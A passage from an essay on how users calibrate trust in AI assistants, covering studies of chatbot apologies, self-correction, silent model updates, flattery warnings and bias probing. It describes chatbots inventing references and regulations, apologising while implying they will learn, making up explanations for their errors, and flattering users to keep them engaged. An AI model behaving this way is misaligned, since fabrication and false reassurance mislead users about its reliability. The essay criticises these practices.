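Companies also choose which figures to publish, and Erlei and colleagues note that sellers have an incentive to reveal favourable results and withhold the rest. They also note that independent checks and compulsory disclosure have worked better in some other markets. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, for example, their practices improved and customers moved to restaurants with better grades. Assistants are harder to grade, because an inspector can look at a whole kitchen but can't try every question a user might ask.

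### Apologies and corrections

When a user points out a mistake, an assistant will probably apologise. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology. Its 162 participants read short conversations in which a user pointed out a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had got the time of a booking wrong, suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, or invented a reference on mindfulness. For each mistake, participants saw every pair of apologies and chose one from each pair.

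The plain apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as a time zone the chatbot had overlooked. The empathic one focused on the harm, such as the time a false reference wastes. For each error, the same correction followed every type of apology.

| Mistake | Preferred apology |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, then empathic, then plain |
| Gender bias | Empathic; no clear difference between the other two |
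| Invented reference | No clear preference |

Across all the mistakes, people preferred explanatory apologies and liked plain ones least. About half of those who chose an explanation said they appreciated knowing what had gone wrong. However, when the chatbot blamed its biased advice on stereotypes in its training data, some people thought it was making excuses. People who enjoyed chatting socially with AI were more likely to choose empathic apologies. If users like Ruth also respond best to warmth, they will favour an apology that contains no information about the error.

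The study recorded which apology people preferred but didn't test whether any of the apologies changed trust or reliance. Every correction also worked, which made apologising look more useful than it is. After the invented reference, the chatbot supplied another, and Alice replied, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" She had looked up the first reference but showed no sign of checking the second. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot had just told her that it answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, so she had good reason to look up the second reference too.

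#### Trust without better reliability

We can estimate how much an apology might mislead a user. If Ruth's trust starts at Beta(8,2), one error lowers it from 80% to about 73%. She would need four right answers in a row to return to 80%, at Beta(12,3). If an apology alone returns her to 80%, she has given it as much weight as four right answers, although it is no evidence that the next citation will be any better.

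In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, about 10% of participants' comments on the booking error and 14% of those on the invented reference expressed the belief that AI can learn or get better. A chatbot may use a correction for the rest of a conversation, or save a note of it, but one user's complaint doesn't normally retrain the model. A chatbot that apologizes and promises to be more careful therefore encourages the mostly false belief that it will learn from the error.

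Research on robots suggests that apologies lose their effect when failures repeat. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed repeatedly. Apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust to its original level, though the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of related work, reports that trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. So people learn to discount apologies, at least when they can see the robot fail again. If Ruth doesn't notice the next false citation, an apology for the last one could continue to reassure her for months.

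It also matters whether the assistant tries to correct its error or only apologises. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to repair its mistake, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. The extra trust is partly reasonable, because a system that catches some of its own errors is safer to rely on. If an assistant gets 20% of answers wrong but corrects half of those before anyone acts on them, only 10% can do damage. But if it corrects an error only after the user finds it, the user still has to do the checking.

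In Sen and Lee's study, a chatbot named Drew made a false health claim, and then Drew, a web page or a second chatbot corrected it. People rated Drew's expertise at 5.5 out of 7 when it corrected itself, and at 4.7 or 4.8 when one of the other sources did. One participant said that Drew's correction had "reinforced my trust in him providing accurate information". However, the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction, so the correction didn't show that Drew could find its own mistakes. All three sources reduced belief in the false claim about equally well. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to prefer self-correction, even where an outside correction would inform users just as well.

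#### What an honest correction would contain

Ruth's assistant could write: "The regulation I cited doesn't exist. I gave the number without looking it up. I cited three others today in the same way, so those need checking too. I could make this mistake again." This message identifies the error and points to other answers that may share it, without implying that anything has improved. If the assistant can give the right regulation, it should link to the official text so Ruth can check it.

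The cause is the hardest part of a correction to get right. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that to apologise well, a system must detect its error, work out who was at fault, explain the cause and change its later behaviour. A language model can write a plausible explanation without knowing why it failed, and that explanation is then made up too. If the cause is unknown, the assistant should say so. Ruth might like the assistant less for such a message, but she would know which citations to look up.

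### When the model changes

Fabes and colleagues pointed out that companies update their models silently. A notice of a change should make Ruth less sure of her estimate of the assistant's accuracy, but shouldn't by itself raise or lower that estimate. Suppose her belief is Beta(80,20) and she decides that her experience of the old model counts for a tenth as much with the new one, so her belief becomes Beta(8,2). She still expects 80% of answers to be right, but if five of the next ten are wrong, her estimate should now drop to 65% instead of 77%.

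If the company announces only that the model is better, she may raise her estimate before she has seen it answer anything. The announcement can be true and still mislead her about her own work. In the example of the 1,000 answers, suppose the new model gets every routine translation right but only 60% of the citations. Its average rises from 90% to 92%, but it invents or misstates 80 citations instead of 60. A useful notice would give the date of the change, list the tasks the company tested the new model on, and name any on which it did worse than the old one.

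The closest evidence on how people react to news of a model change comes from research on robots. Sen and Lee cite research in which a robot failed and then showed that it had improved, and trust in it rose above its starting level. This supports demonstrating an improvement rather than promising one, but it doesn't show how users react to news that a model has improved in some ways and worsened in others.

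Users can notice some changes without being told. Many people complained that GPT-5 seemed colder than GPT-4o as soon as OpenAI switched them over. A change of tone is obvious within a few messages, but detecting a fall in citation accuracy from 70% to 60% would take hundreds of checks. Companies therefore have the most reason to disclose changes that users would struggle to notice themselves.

### What the company gains

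A user who knows that a company profits from her continued use has a reason to question whether the assistant is benevolent, and therefore whether it shares her goals. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing the disclosure of this profit motive. Two of their banners warned people about flattery, which can keep users coming back. One read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the other also warned that this harms relationships and well-being.

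Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot's morals and its performance, and made people slightly less likely to say they would use it again. The largest effect was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust. If we picked at random one person who had seen the warning with that effect and one who had seen no label, the first would report less moral trust about 55% of the time.

Neither warning reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. The warnings may still have had small benefits, because the margins of error for people's belief that they were right included effects larger than 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest the researchers considered worth detecting.

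The researchers suggest that people may think flattery works only on others, or that a warning makes them feel they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more. The banners also didn't reduce people's feeling of being understood and cared for, and that feeling may be what persuades them. Ruth could accept that her assistant's maker wants her subscription and still feel that the assistant itself is on her side.

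Some states have restricted the practices themselves, at least for minors. Tobey and colleagues list measures against offering children points or rewards to keep them engaged. From July 2027, California will require companies to turn off a chatbot's long-term memory for children by default. An assistant that can't recall earlier conversations has less chance to appear to share a child's values, even if the child never reads a notice.

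### When openness raises trust

A company that admits its assistant has faults may increase users' trust. Sen and Lee describe research by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people found agents that corrected their own mistakes more capable than agents that made none. Inviting users to look for problems can have a similar effect.

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair answers. They held 551 conversations with it and flagged anything that concerned them, but often didn't find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem. Participants who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

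Failing to find a fault is evidence that it isn't there, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to reveal it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is biased and, if it is, her questions have a 10% chance of exposing the bias. After finding nothing, she should still put the chance of bias at 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. If she believes her questions had a 90% chance of exposing it, she will put the chance of bias at 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

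Tolsdorf said in the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* that ordinary users seem to lack good strategies for probing a chatbot, especially for subtle problems such as implicit bias. Users tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, and took a professional tone, quick replies and cited sources as signs of reliability. People who treated the session as an audit probably trusted their own searches too much.

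That doesn't explain why trust also rose among people who found problems. They may have expected worse. Or they may have found the chatbot useful while testing it, in which case an hour of ordinary use might have raised their ratings as much.

A company could avoid this effect by publishing what professional testers found, how many attempts they made, and what they didn't test. It could also give users questions the assistant is known to get wrong, with the right answers. If Ruth tried one of these and saw the assistant make up a regulation, she would learn more than she would from spending an afternoon trying to find errors herself.
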